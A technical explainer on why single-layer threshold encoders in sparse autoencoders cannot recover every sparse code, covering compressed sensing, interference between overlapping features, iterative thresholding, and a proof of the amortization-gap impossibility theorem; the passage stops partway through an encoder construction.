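# Why a single-layer threshold encoder cannot recover every sparse code

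## What is the encoder asked to recover, and when is there a unique answer?

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network trained on the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, to break that activity into features that a person can interpret. Its encoder turns a vector of activity into a long list of feature strengths, nearly all zero, and its decoder rebuilds the vector from the list. The standard encoder multiplies the vector by a matrix once, then applies a threshold that sets small values to zero. Compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering sparse lists of numbers from few measurements, shows that the activity vector often contains enough information to determine the whole list, but an encoder this simple still cannot return the right list in every case. Researchers disagree about how much of the error in real SAEs comes from this limit and how much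 comes from feature directions that the SAE learned incorrectly.

### Features and superposition

When a language model processes a text, each layer computes a vector x of M numbers, called its activations. In a typical model, M is a few thousand. A feature is a property of the input, such as whether the text is a question, has positive sentiment or is about dogs. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (Garg, Kleinberg and Peng, 2026) defines a feature as any function that assigns a number to a text. Under this definition, features exist independently of any network, and a given network may or may not store them.

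According to the linear representation hypothesis, a network stores each feature as a fixed direction in the space of activations and adds up the directions of the features that are present, each multiplied by its strength. To illustrate this, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, passed three pictures through an image-recognition network, one of an elephant, one of a pink ball and one of both together. The activations for the first two, added up, came close to the activations for the third. Over ten such examples, which are too few to show that the hypothesis holds generally, the match was statistically significant in the activations but not in the raw pixels.

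In symbols, let d_i be the direction of feature i, scaled to length one, and s_i its strength. Then

x = s_1 d_1 + s_2 d_2 + … + s_N d_N = Ds,

where the dictionary D is the matrix with the N directions as its columns. The list s is the code. Any one text involves only a few of all possible concepts, so most entries of s are zero. A code with at most K non-zero entries is K-sparse, and the set of features with non-zero entries is its support.

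Superposition means having more features than dimensions (N > M). At most M directions in M-dimensional space can be mutually perpendicular, but if small overlaps are allowed, the number of directions that fit grows exponentially with M. Superposition could therefore explain how a network with a few thousand dimensions handles a far larger number of concepts. The overlaps cause interference, in which one active feature disturbs the reading of another.

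Nobody has shown that activations have this form. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, postulate it and add the condition that strengths are never negative. They also give reasons for doubt. SAEs that differ only in their random starting point learn different features, and broad features in small SAEs tend to split into narrower ones in larger SAEs. They then derive predictions from the postulate and test them on SAEs with 512 to 131,072 features. About 70% of the features that SAEs of size 4K recovered had a match in every larger SAE. This is evidence for some stable set of features, but the theorems of compressed sensing assume something stronger, that an exactly or nearly sparse code lies behind every activation.

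### The autoencoder

An SAE estimates the code with its encoder and the activation with its decoder:

f(x) = σ(Wx + b), x̂ = D̂ f(x) + c.

Here W is a matrix with one row per feature, b and c are vectors of constants, σ is the threshold function and D̂ is the SAE's own estimate of the dictionary. Training adjusts all of these to make

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₁

small on average over a large collection of activations. The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the absolute feature strengths, and the constant λ sets how heavily it counts, so that training favours codes with few active features. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, fix the columns of D̂ at length one, because otherwise training could reduce the penalty by lengthening the columns and shrinking the codes in proportion.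 The true code s appears nowhere in the loss. An SAE can only find it if good sparse reconstruction happens to require it.

Three threshold functions are in common use. With z = Wx + b, they are:

- ReLU: σ(z)_i = max(0, z_i).
- JumpReLU: σ(z)_i = z_i if z_i > θ_i, and 0 otherwise, where θ_i is a positive threshold that the SAE learns for feature i.
- TopK: σ(z)_i = z_i if z_i is among the K largest entries of z, and 0 otherwise.

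With ReLU, a negative bias b_i acts as a threshold, but it also lowers every value that passes the threshold. JumpReLU separates the two effects. TopK enforces sparsity directly, and its threshold varies by input because it depends on how large the other entries are. Before applying the threshold, all three encoders score each feature with one weighted sum of the activations, and that feature's weights are the same for every input.

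### Why N unknowns can follow from M equations

The equation x = Ds gives M conditions on N unknowns. When N > M, it has infinitely many solutions if it has any. For example, if M = 2, N = 3 and the directions are d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (0, 1) and d_3 = (1, 1)/√2, then the code (3 − t/√2, 3 − t/√2, t) produces the activation x = (3, 3) for any number t. If we know that only one feature is active, the only solution is t = 3√2, where the third feature is active alone at strength 4.24. If two features may be active, (3, 3, 0) also qualifies, so the solution is no longer unique.

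Suppose two K-sparse codes s and s′ give the same activation, so that D(s − s′) = 0. Each code has at most K non-zero entries, so their difference has at most 2K. If the difference is not zero, the equation is a linear dependence among at most 2K columns of D. The codes must therefore be the same if no 2K columns are linearly dependent. Conversely, if 2K columns are linearly dependent, moving half of the terms to the other side of the equation gives two different K-sparse codes with the same activation. Chou, Maly and Rauhut (2026), in *Compressive Sensing*, prove the equivalence in this form.

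More than M vectors in M dimensions are always linearly dependent, so uniqueness for every K-sparse code needs M ≥ 2K. Chou and his co-authors add that M = 2K is also enough for a suitably built dictionary and any N from 2K upwards, so the required M does not depend on the number of features, N. In the example above, where M = 2, uniqueness is possible for K = 1 but not for K = 2. The main synthetic test of O'Neill and colleagues has N = 16, M = 8 and K = 3. Here M exceeds 2K = 6, and a dictionary with random directions makes every code unique.

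### A unique code can still be hard to find

Uniqueness is a property of D, and knowing that it holds doesn't give a method for computing s from x. The obvious method is to look for the sparsest code that satisfies Ds = x, but that problem is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm solves every instance in a reasonable time. A brute-force search would try each possible support. There are 560 supports for N = 16 and K = 3, and about 10^442 for a million features with 100 active. For this reason, Candes and Tao (2004), in *Decoding by Linear Programming*, described their own uniqueness result as "an abstract existence argument".

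Interpretability research has often conflated whether a feature is present in the activations with whether a particular encoder can extract it. Elhage and colleagues, in their 2022 work on superposition, wrote that linear representations make features "linearly accessible". Garg and colleagues separate the two, noting that a network can write its features into x by a linear map while no linear map reads them back out. This distinction is central to the limits of SAE encoders, since an encoder may fail to extract a feature that is present in the activations.

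Bare uniqueness is also fragile. If d_1 and d_2 are independent but differ by only 0.001, the codes "feature 1 at strength one" and "feature 2 at strength one" yield activations 0.001 apart, and the slightest noise makes them indistinguishable. Candes and Tao introduced a stronger condition that excludes such cases, the restricted isometry property. For a sparsity level S, the restricted isometry constant δ_S is the smallest number for which

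(1 − δ_S)‖v‖² ≤ ‖Dv‖² ≤ (1 + δ_S)‖v‖²

holds for every vector v with at most S non-zero entries. In words, D nearly preserves the length of sparse vectors, although it must crush many others to zero. Setting S = 2K and v = s − s′ gives

‖Ds − Ds′‖ ≥ √(1 − δ_2K) · ‖s − s′‖,

so two codes that are far apart produce activations that are far apart. If δ_2K < 1, the code is unique. The smaller δ_2K is, the more noise the code can withstand. Only the left-hand inequality does this work, as Blanchard, Cartis and Tanner (2010), in *Compressed Sensing*, point out.

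### Basis pursuit and lasso

Compressed sensing became practical when researchers replaced the count of non-zero entries with the sum of their absolute values. Basis pursuit is the problem

minimize ‖s‖₁ subject to Ds = x.

This is a linear program, which standard software solves in polynomial time. In the small example, the sum is 6 − 0.41t for t between 0 and 4.24, so it is smallest at t = 4.24, which gives the one-feature code.

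Basis pursuit recovers every code with at most K active features exactly when D has the null space property: for every non-zero vector h with Dh = 0 and every set of K features, the entries of h inside the set have a smaller total absolute value than the entries outside it. Every solution other than the true code s has the form s + h. On the support of s, adding h can reduce the sum of absolute values by at most the total absolute value of h's entries there. Off the support, where s is zero, each entry of h adds its absolute value to the sum. Under the null space property the increase is larger than the decrease, so every other solution has a larger sum than s. In the example, h is proportional to (−0.71, −0.71, 1). Its largest entry has absolute value 1, which is less than the other two combined (1.41), so basis pursuit recovers every one-feature code.

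The null space property follows whenever δ_2K < 1/√2, about 0.71, and Chou and colleagues report that this constant cannot be increased. Uniqueness requires only δ_2K < 1. For a dictionary with δ_2K between the two values, every K-sparse code is unique, but this theorem does not guarantee that basis pursuit will find it.

Real activations contain noise and small contributions that no sparse code explains, so forcing Ds = x exactly is unwise. The lasso relaxes the constraint:

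minimize ½‖x − Ds‖² + λ‖s‖₁.

Under a somewhat stronger null space property, methods of this type return a code whose error is at most proportional to the size of the noise plus the size of the part of s outside its K largest entries. The penalty also shrinks every strength towards zero, so the recovered values are slightly too small for any positive λ.

A simple way to solve the lasso is the iterative soft-thresholding algorithm, ISTA. It starts from ŝ = 0 and repeats

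ŝ ← T(ŝ + ηDᵀ(x − Dŝ)),

where η is a step size and T moves each entry towards zero by ηλ, stopping at zero. The term x − Dŝ is the residual, the part of the activation that the current estimate leaves unexplained. FISTA is an accelerated version of the same procedure. If strengths cannot be negative, T becomes a ReLU with a bias of −ηλ, and the first pass, starting from zero, is

ŝ = ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ).

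This is an SAE encoder with W = ηDᵀ and b = −ηλ. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, likewise compares a ReLU encoder to a learned version of ISTA without the refinement steps, and a TopK encoder to one learned step of hard thresholding. An SAE may learn better weights than ηDᵀ, but it never computes a residual from its first estimate to correct that estimate.

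### How many dimensions it takes

For recovery that tolerates noise, M = 2K is too few. Chou and colleagues give the requirement as

M ≥ C · K · log(eN/K)

for some constant C, with e = 2.718…. No method achieves stable recovery of all K-sparse codes with fewer dimensions than this order, and a dictionary with random Gaussian entries achieves it with high probability. The logarithm comes from the number of possible supports, whose own logarithm is about K log(N/K) plus a multiple of K. The textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) reaches the same order from the 2K-sparse differences, at about 2K log(N/2K).

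Many papers on SAEs quote the formula as K log(N/K), omitting a constant that matters. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) consider a million features with 100 active and, setting the constant C to one, arrive at about 920 dimensions, well below the 4,096 of a typical language model. *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* (2010) gives a bound with explicit constants for basis pursuit on a single fixed code, where 2K ln(N/K) + 1.25K + 1 random Gaussian measurements suffice with high probability. For very large problems, *Average Case Recovery Analysis of Tomographic Compressive Sensing* (2012) lists approximate thresholds for Gaussian matrices, one for recovering most codes and one for recovering all of them, which differ by a factor of e. The table applies these formulas to the same case.

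| Requirement | Formula | M for N = 1,000,000 and K = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Every code unique, no noise, any amount of computation | 2K | 200 |
| Usual quotation, constant set to one | K ln(N/K) | about 920 |
| Basis pursuit, most codes, large-size approximation | M = 2K ln(N/M) | about 1,300 |
| Basis pursuit, one fixed code, explicit bound | 2K ln(N/K) + 1.25K + 1 | about 1,970 |
| Basis pursuit, all codes, large-size approximation | M = 2eK ln(N/M) | about 3,100 |

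A width of 4,096 is large enough for every row, but the margin falls from more than a factor of four to about a third. N and K are guesses, since nobody knows their values for a real model. With twice as many active features, 4,096 would be too small for the last row.

Proofs that use restricted isometry give far worse constants. Candes and Tao could guarantee recovery at M = N/2 only for K up to 0.00023N, while in their experiments basis pursuit succeeded up to about 0.17N. Part of that gap arises because the proof covers all codes, while the experiments only sampled them. Much of it arises because the method gives loose bounds. Blanchard and colleagues compared three ways of analysing Gaussian matrices and found restricted isometry "dramatically weaker" than the two geometric ones.

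If the strengths are known to be non-negative, 2K + 1 measurements are enough with a suitably designed dictionary. With random dictionaries, the benefit of knowing this depends on the ratio M/N. *Message Passing Algorithms for Compressed Sensing* (2009) shows a higher recovery threshold for non-negative codes than for signed ones at every ratio, but the two thresholds approach the same form as M/N goes to zero. In the table's example, M/N is 0.004 for a 4,096-dimensional model, so little of the advantage should remain.

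A harder problem is that a trained network's dictionary is not a random matrix. Checking restricted isometry for a given D means examining every set of 2K columns, which is feasible only at small sizes. The best explicit constructions known need M to grow almost as fast as K². Donoho and Tanner (2009) report reassuring evidence in *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry*. For Gaussian matrices, theory predicts a sharp boundary between combinations of K, M and N where basis pursuit recovers nearly all codes and those where it recovers almost none. They solved 2,948,000 recovery problems with eight other families of matrices and found the boundary almost exactly where the Gaussian theory predicts, but all of these families were still random or close to it. Vompa notes that in a language model, features that occur together, such as "Christmas" and "December",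 can have similar directions. No result here covers a dictionary with many clusters of similar directions.

### Four standards of success

Results about encoders are easy to misread, because "recovering the code" can mean several things. Let ŝ be the estimate.

Recovering the **exact values** means ŝ = s. Basis pursuit does this when there is no noise and the null space property holds. The lasso does not, because it shrinks the coefficients.

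Recovering **approximate values** means that |ŝ_i − s_i| < ε for every feature i, including inactive ones. Garg and colleagues use this standard and keep strengths between −1 and 1 so that ε has a fixed scale.

**Correct support** requires only identifying which features are active. It holds if some threshold τ lies above every inactive reading and below every active one. Approximate values give correct support when the weakest active feature is stronger than 2ε, because inactive readings then stay below ε and active ones above it. But an encoder can identify the right features and still get all their strengths wrong. If D is known, ordinary least squares then finds the correct strengths, since only K unknowns remain.

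**Coverage** is how many codes the guarantee applies to, and it combines with each of the other three. A uniform guarantee holds for every K-sparse code, including the one whose active features overlap in the least favorable way. A typical-case guarantee holds with high probability, but results differ in what they treat as random. Donoho and Tanner fix the dictionary and count the share of codes that basis pursuit recovers. The bound in *The Convex Geometry of Linear Inverse Problems* applies to a fixed code and a random dictionary. Vompa fixes the support and draws the dictionary, the strengths and the noise at random. A trained network has one dictionary and must handle many codes, so counting codes for a fixed dictionary comes closest to the practical case. Even then, "most codes" gives every support equal weight, while real text combines some features more often than others.

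### Amortized inference and the amortization gap

Basis pursuit, lasso and FISTA are forms of per-input inference, which means they solve a separate optimization problem for each activation. This takes a lot of compute over the very large collections of activations on which researchers train SAEs. Amortized inference instead learns one function and applies it to every input. An SAE encoder is such a function, and running it takes very little compute.

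The amortization gap is how much worse the learned function's answer is than the best answer per-input inference could give. The term comes from work on variational autoencoders, where it has a more formal definition. For SAEs, the gap's size depends on how success is measured, because an encoder may have a large gap in the code's exact values and none in its support (which entries are nonzero).

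Everything above took D as known, but an SAE has to learn it. Barin-Pacela and colleagues therefore separate the question of whether x determines the code once D is given from the question of whether a collection of activations determines D. Restricted isometry settles only the first question. For any invertible matrix A, (DA)(A⁻¹s) equals Ds, so other dictionaries fit the activations equally well unless sparsity across many different inputs rules them out. If the learned directions are wrong, even accurate inference on each input will return a code for the wrong features. An experiment that compares an SAE with classical sparse coding, each using the dictionary it learned, therefore measures the encoder and the dictionary together. To isolate the amortization gap, both methods have to use the same D.

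## Why does one linear map with a threshold misread overlapping features?

An SAE encoder scores feature i with one row of the matrix W, written here as w_i. Since x = Ds, the score before the bias is

w_i · x = s_i (w_i · d_i) + Σ_{j≠i} s_j (w_i · d_j),

where the dot stands for the inner product. If w_i is scaled so that w_i · d_i = 1, the first term is the strength of feature i, which is what the encoder should return. The sum is the interference. Every other active feature adds its own strength times the overlap between its direction and w_i. Garg and colleagues call a contribution positive interference if it inflates the reading and negative interference if it deflates it. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, write out the same sum for w_i = d_i and point out that it remains even when the SAE has learned the true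 dictionary perfectly. The errors below therefore have nothing to do with badly learned directions.

### Three kinds of error

Suppose the directions for "Christmas" and "December" have an overlap of 0.4, and the encoder reads each feature along its own direction. A text about Christmas in July, an example from Vompa, has Christmas at strength 2 and December at 0. The December reading is 0 + 2 × 0.4 = 0.8, a false positive caused by interference from Christmas. Negative interference can also hide a feature that is present. If the feature has strength 0.5 and the interference is −0.6, the reading is −0.1, which ReLU sets to zero. Even when a feature passes the threshold, interference makes its measured strength wrong.

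Inactive features are slightly more exposed to interference than active ones because, as Vompa notes, all K active features interfere with the reading of an inactive feature, but only the other K − 1 interfere with the reading of an active one. Rescaling the activations, as language models do between layers, doesn't help, because it multiplies the true strength and the interference by the same factor.

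The encoder could choose better weights, because w_i need not point along d_i, and interference comes from the overlap between w_i and the other features' directions. Garg and colleagues illustrate this with "cat" and "happy", two features with overlapping directions in a plane. If the weights for each feature are perpendicular to the other feature's direction, both readings are exact. This works as long as d_i is not a linear combination of the other directions. If it is, any w_i perpendicular to all the others is also perpendicular to d_i, so the reading is always zero. When there are more features than dimensions, d_i usually is such a combination. Better weights can then move interference from one pair of features to another but not remove it, although it may be small in high dimensions, and some arrangements make it harmless.

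### Moving the bias

Raising the threshold can remove a false positive, but it can also reject texts that do contain the feature. In the example, the threshold for December would have to be above 0.8 to reject the text about Christmas in July. That threshold would also reject a text that mentions December in passing, with strength 0.6 and no Christmas, because its reading is 0.6. A threshold below 0.6 would accept both texts. No threshold is right for both, because the false reading is larger than the true one.

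With ReLU, a higher threshold also lowers every strength that passes it. A bias of −0.8 turns December's strengths of 1 and 2 into 0.2 and 1.2. Rescaling does not undo the distortion, as *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) points out. Multiplying the outputs by 5/3 restores the second value to 2, but the first becomes 0.33 instead of 1.

JumpReLU avoids this distortion. To test how much this matters, Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *Jumping Ahead*, trained SAEs with about 131,000 features on Gemma 2 9B, an open language model from Google. At equal sparsity, JumpReLU SAEs reconstructed the activations at least as accurately as TopK SAEs and more accurately than gated SAEs, an earlier design that also separates detecting a feature from measuring its strength. Better reconstruction does not show that the codes are closer to the true ones, which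 nobody knows for Gemma.

JumpReLU still trades off false positives against missed features because its threshold θ_i is the same for every input. Rajamanoharan and colleagues derive a formula in which θ_i stops changing during training when the mean gain in reconstruction from keeping the feature equals the sparsity penalty λ. The mean is taken over all activations whose reading lies exactly at the threshold. Some of those activations contain the feature and others contain only interference, but the encoder treats them alike.

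### Three directions in a plane

A case with three features in two dimensions is small enough to work through completely. O'Neill and colleagues use a case of this size, with at most two features active, to illustrate their general impossibility theorem, which rests on the rank of the encoder's scores. Take three unit vectors at 120 degrees to one another:

d_1 = (1, 0), d_2 = (−0.5, 0.866), d_3 = (−0.5, −0.866).

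Any two of them have an inner product of −0.5. Strengths cannot be negative, and at most two features are active at once.

The code s = (1, 0.4, 0) produces the activation x = (0.8, 0.346). With W = Dᵀ and no bias, the readings are

- feature 1: 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8
- feature 2: 0.4 − 0.5 × 1 = −0.1
- feature 3: −0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = −0.7

ReLU returns (0.8, 0, 0). It loses feature 2 and makes feature 1 too weak.

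The activation nevertheless determines the code. Let S be the sum of the three strengths. Each reading equals s_i minus half the sum of the other two strengths, which is 1.5 s_i − 0.5 S. Multiplying by 2/3 gives s_i − S/3, which is too low by S/3 for every feature. At least one feature is inactive and none is negative, so the smallest true strength is zero. Subtracting the smallest scaled reading from all three therefore recovers the strengths. In the example, the scaled readings are (0.533, −0.067, −0.467), and subtracting −0.467 from each gives (1, 0.4, 0).

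This depends on strengths being non-negative. The three directions add up to zero, so adding the same number to every entry of a code leaves the activation unchanged. If strengths could be negative, (1, 0.4, 0) and (0.6, 0, −0.4) would both have two active features and produce the same activation. Among non-negative codes that differ only by a constant added to every entry, only one has an entry equal to zero. But non-negativity alone does not guarantee uniqueness. In the earlier example with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1)/√2, the third feature can replace the first two, and both codes are non-negative.

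### Why other weights or biases do not help

A positive bias would make the encoder detect feature 2 here, but also report it in some codes where it is absent. With b_2 = 0.2, the reading of −0.1 becomes 0.1, which ReLU leaves unchanged. But the code (0.2, 0, 0), which doesn't contain feature 2, gives the same reading, −0.5 × 0.2 = −0.1. No function of that reading alone can therefore return 0.4 for one code and 0 for the other.

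Different weights cannot solve the problem either. Feature 1 is active whenever x lies less than 120 degrees from d_1 on either side, a range of 240 degrees. A ReLU or JumpReLU feature fires on a half-plane, which covers only 180 degrees of directions if its boundary passes through the origin. A bias shifts the boundary, but this adds directions only for activations close to the origin, including some directions in which feature 1 is inactive.

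Feature 1 is weakly active in the codes (0.1, 1, 0) and (0.1, 0, 1). The midpoint of their activations is the activation of (0.1, 0.5, 0.5). Subtracting 0.1 from every entry leaves the activation unchanged, so (0, 0.4, 0.4), in which feature 1 is off, has the same activation. The encoder's score for feature 1, w · x + b, is the average of the two codes' scores at this midpoint. If the encoder detects feature 1 in both codes, it must therefore also detect it at the midpoint, which is a false positive for (0, 0.4, 0.4). It can avoid this error only by missing feature 1 in at least one of the two original codes.

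ReLU and JumpReLU SAEs work only if a hyperplane separates the activations that contain a feature from those that don't, which *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) describes as a hidden assumption about the data. The assumption fails in the three-vector example, even though the features there are linear in the sense that x = Ds.

TopK does not have this restriction, because whether it keeps a feature depends on all the other readings. For W = Dᵀ and K = 2, it discards only the smallest of the three readings, and feature 1 has the smallest reading only within the 120-degree sector opposite d_1. So TopK finds the correct support for every code with exactly two active features. For (1, 0.4, 0), it keeps 0.8 and −0.1. These strengths are wrong. An implementation that also sets negative values to zero would lose feature 2 again unless a bias raised its reading.

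No choice of weights gives TopK the right strengths for all codes. The strength of feature 1 is ⅔(r_1 − r_3) when feature 3 is off and ⅔(r_1 − r_2) when feature 2 is off, where r_i is the reading along d_i. The correct weights for feature 1 therefore depend on which of the other features is active, but an encoder with a single row of weights for each feature has to use the same weights in both cases.

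### Correcting the first estimate

The ReLU output (0.8, 0, 0) gives a reconstruction of (0.8, 0), which leaves a residual of (0, 0.346). Reading the residual along d_2 gives +0.3. Feature 2's earlier reading was negative only because it included feature 1's contribution, which the residual removes. An SAE encoder applies its linear map and threshold once, so it never computes this residual.

Iterative thresholding goes on. For non-negative strengths, the ISTA update can be rearranged as

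ŝ ← ReLU(ηDᵀx − ηλ + (I − ηDᵀD)ŝ),

where I is the identity matrix. In the first pass, starting from zero, the last term vanishes and leaves the SAE encoder described earlier. *Discriminative Recurrent Sparse Auto-Encoders* (2013) gives the update in this form and names I − ηDᵀD the explaining-away matrix. Its entry for two different features i and j is −η d_i · d_j. If their directions have a positive overlap, the current estimate of j lowers the next estimate of i, which removes the part of the reading that j has already accounted for. If the overlap is negative, the estimate of j raises that of i.

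The step size η must not be too large. *SC-VAE* (2023) uses 1/L, where L is at least the largest eigenvalue of DᵀD. For the three vectors at 120 degrees, that eigenvalue is 3/2, so setting L = 3/2 gives η = 2/3. With no penalty (λ = 0) and the activation of (1, 0.4, 0), the passes run as follows.

| Pass | Estimate | Length of the residual | Residual read along d_2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0, 0) | 0.872 | −0.1 |
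| 1 | (0.533, 0, 0) | 0.437 | 0.167 |
| 2 | (0.711, 0.111, 0) | 0.289 | 0.144 |
| 3 | (0.807, 0.207, 0) | 0.193 | 0.096 |
| 10 | (0.989, 0.389, 0) | 0.011 | 0.006 |

The first pass misses feature 2, as the SAE encoder does. The second pass recovers it, and the error in both strengths then shrinks by a third with each pass. In this example every entry of I − ηDᵀD is 1/3, so each pass adds a third of the current total strength to all three values before applying ReLU. This gradually undoes the common shift of S/3 that the interference caused. *SC-VAE* calls I − ηDᵀD the "mutual inhibition matrix", but here all overlaps are negative, so the features raise one another's values.

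Without a penalty, the result depends on the starting point. The code (2, 1.4, 1) reproduces x as well as the sparse code does, and so does any other code formed by adding a constant to all three entries. The procedure reaches the sparse code because it starts from zero and approaches from below. A positive λ would favour the sparse code from any starting point.

*k-Sparse Autoencoders* (Makhzani and Frey, 2013) starts from an algorithm that alternates between two steps. It picks the K features with the largest readings, which corresponds to TopK, and then finds their strengths by least squares. The interference acts like noise in the choice of features, and its variance falls with each round. For (1, 0.4, 0), one round is enough, because the first step picks features 1 and 2 and least squares then gives their exact strengths. The paper's autoencoder keeps the first step but drops the second,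 because solving a least-squares problem for every input takes a lot of computation. Instead, gradient descent during training adjusts the encoder's weights towards the least-squares solution, but all inputs share those weights, and the least-squares solution is different for every support.

Learned ISTA turns each pass into a network layer with trained weights. The textbook *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026) presents it as a deep network for sparse coding, and the SAE encoder as a one-layer network trained with the lasso loss. O'Neill and colleagues limit their impossibility theorem to single-pass encoders, so it does not apply to methods that refine their estimate over several passes or layers.

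### Explaining away

Statisticians call the underlying pattern of reasoning explaining away, in which evidence for one cause of an observation lowers the probability of another possible cause. Vafaii and colleagues use the standard example of a wet lawn, which either rain or a sprinkler could have caused. A wet roof is evidence for rain, and once rain accounts for the wet lawn, there is less reason to believe the sprinkler was on, even though the roof is not direct evidence about the sprinkler.

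They turned this into a sparse coding problem with two features, rain and the sprinkler, each on with a prior probability of 0.1. The activation has two entries, the wetness of the lawn and the wetness of the roof, plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1.05. Rain adds (2, 3) and the sprinkler adds (2, 0). They computed the exact probabilities and compared them with those from the best possible encoder that applies a function of any shape to one weighted sum per feature. They also tested BeFOND, their own sparse coding model, which has no encoder and repeatedly updates its estimate for each input. The lawn has a wetness of 2 in both cases below.

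| Method | Sprinkler, roof halfway between dry and wet (1.5) | Sprinkler, roof wet (3) |
|---|---|---|
| Exact probability | 0.292 | 0.033 |
| BeFOND | 0.229 | 0.020 |
| Best encoder with one weighted sum | 0.139 | 0.064 |

Reading the sprinkler along its own direction, (2, 0), would give it the same score in both cases, since that direction ignores the roof. The fitted encoder did better by giving the roof a negative weight. Its weights for the sprinkler point 20 degrees below the lawn axis. A direction 34 degrees below the axis would cancel rain completely but let in more noise. Because the roof's weight is the same for every input, it lowers the sprinkler's score too much when the roof is ambiguous, where the encoder gives the sprinkler less than half its true probability, and too little when the roof is wet. Averaged over all inputs, the KL divergence from the exact probabilities was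 0.0216 for the encoder and 0.0085 for BeFOND.

This example has only two features in two dimensions, so there is no superposition. Without noise, an encoder with the right weights would read both features exactly. The task is also harder in one respect than recovering a code, because the encoder has to return the correct probability for every input. What the example does isolate is the reason why fixed weights fall short. For two features of this on-or-off kind, Vafaii and colleagues derive how the log-odds of feature 1 change as the activation x changes. With noise of standard deviation one, the ideal weights at x are

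d_1 − c(x) d_2,

where c(x) is the amount by which the presence of feature 1 would lower the probability of feature 2. If x leaves no doubt about feature 2, c(x) is close to zero and the ideal weights are simply d_1. If feature 2 is uncertain and its direction overlaps with d_1, the ideal weights turn away from d_2. They change from one input to the next, and a row of W cannot. From this Vafaii and colleagues prove that no encoder with one weighted sum per feature, ReLU and JumpReLU included, can return the exact probability of a feature whose direction is neither perpendicular nor parallel to some other feature's. The proof does not cover TopK.

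They also tested what explaining away contributes when many features overlap. Using synthetic data with 16,384 known features in 256 dimensions, they trained versions of BeFOND with 4,096 features, with and without interactions between features. They scored each version by the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), which pairs learned directions with true ones and averages how well they align, with 1 for a perfect match. Without interactions, the MCC was 0.28. Allowing features to suppress one another raised it to 0.69. Allowing them only to raise one another left it at 0.28 and switched on nearly all 4,096 features for almost any input. The three-vector example, where a feature needs to be raised, is therefore not typical of this data. The experiment used a single random seed. Each version also learned its own dictionary, so the difference reflects better learning as well as better inference.

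Vafaii and colleagues prove that BeFOND's estimates are eventually closer to the exact probabilities, on average, than those of any encoder with one weighted sum per feature, but only if the overlaps are not too strong relative to the noise. When there are more features than dimensions and all features are equally strong, their strength must be less than twice the standard deviation of the noise, which excludes features that stand out clearly. Beyond that limit, the function that BeFOND minimizes can have several local minima, one for each competing explanation, and its repeated updates may settle in the wrong one.

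## What does the impossibility theorem for SAE encoders prove?

With three directions in a plane, no choice of weights lets a single-layer encoder get the strengths right for every code. O'Neill and colleagues (ICML 2025) proved a similar result for larger dictionaries with more features than dimensions. Their Theorem 3.1 considers all codes with at most K active features, where K ≥ 2, and a dictionary of N features in M dimensions that has the restricted isometry property, with K log(N/K) ≤ M < N. Under these conditions, an SAE whose encoder is one linear map followed by a nonlinearity must have a non-zero amortization gap, meaning that the encoder gets the strengths of at least one code wrong even though the activation determines the code.

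### The proof

The written proof covers ReLU encoders without biases. Since x = Ds, such an encoder returns ReLU(WDs). Let G = WD, an N × N matrix. One unit of feature j adds G_ij to the reading of feature i, so the diagonal entries are the signal and the other entries are the interference. Suppose strengths are never negative and the encoder returns every code exactly.

If only feature j is active, at strength a, its reading is a·G_jj. This must equal a, so G_jj = 1. The reading of any other feature i is a·G_ij, which ReLU must set to zero, so G_ij ≤ 0.

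Adding two such codes makes feature i active at strength a and feature j active at strength c. The reading of feature i is then a + c·G_ij, which must still equal a, so G_ij = 0. Any two features may be active together, so every off-diagonal entry of G is zero, and G is the identity matrix.

The identity matrix has rank N. But G is the product of D, which maps codes into M dimensions, and W, which maps them back to N dimensions, so its rank is at most M. Since M < N, G cannot equal the identity, and no such encoder exists.

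In the three-vector example with W = Dᵀ, G has ones on the diagonal and −0.5 everywhere else. The encoder recovers the code exactly when one feature is active, because ReLU sets the negative readings to zero, but a second active feature lowers the reading of the first. To prevent this, w_1 would have to be perpendicular to both d_2 and d_3, and the only such vector in the plane is the zero vector.

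The printed proof has 2 < K where it adds the two codes, but K = 2 is enough. The strengths a and c can be any fixed positive numbers, so the proof also covers features that are only on or off. The strengths can also be arbitrarily small, which lets O'Neill and colleagues extend the result to codes with a limited total strength instead of a limited number of active features.

### Why losing dimensions is not enough

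ReLU can restore the rank lost in going from N dimensions to M, so the loss of dimensions is not enough to prove the theorem. Short explanations tend to stop at that loss. O'Neill and colleagues note in a figure caption that the readings before ReLU are at most M-dimensional, and Klindt and colleagues attribute the failure to an encoder too simple to get from M dimensions back to N. A matrix with many zeros may have high rank, and replacing the zeros with suitable negative numbers can lower it. Gillis, Porcelli and Seraghiti (2025), in *An extrapolated and provably convergent algorithm for nonlinear matrix decomposition*, use this to compress sparse data by storing the low-rank matrix and applying ReLU to get the original back. In the most extreme case, an identity matrix of any size is the ReLU of some matrix of rank 3, a result that Seraghiti, Awari and colleagues (2023) credit to Lawrence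 Saul in *Accelerated Algorithms for Nonlinear Matrix Decomposition with the ReLU function*.

Three dimensions are therefore enough to read any number of features, provided that only one is active at a time. An explicit encoder is easy to write down, although the theorem paper does not include one. Place N points evenly around a circle, at angles θ_1 to θ_N, and lift them into three dimensions by giving each the same third coordinate:

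d_i = (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, 1)/√2.

With q = cos(2π/N), the cosine of the angle between neighbouring points, choose the encoder weights

w_i = √2 (cos θ_i, sin θ_i, −q)/(1 − q).

The entries of G are then

w_i · d_j = (cos(θ_i − θ_j) − q)/(1 − q).

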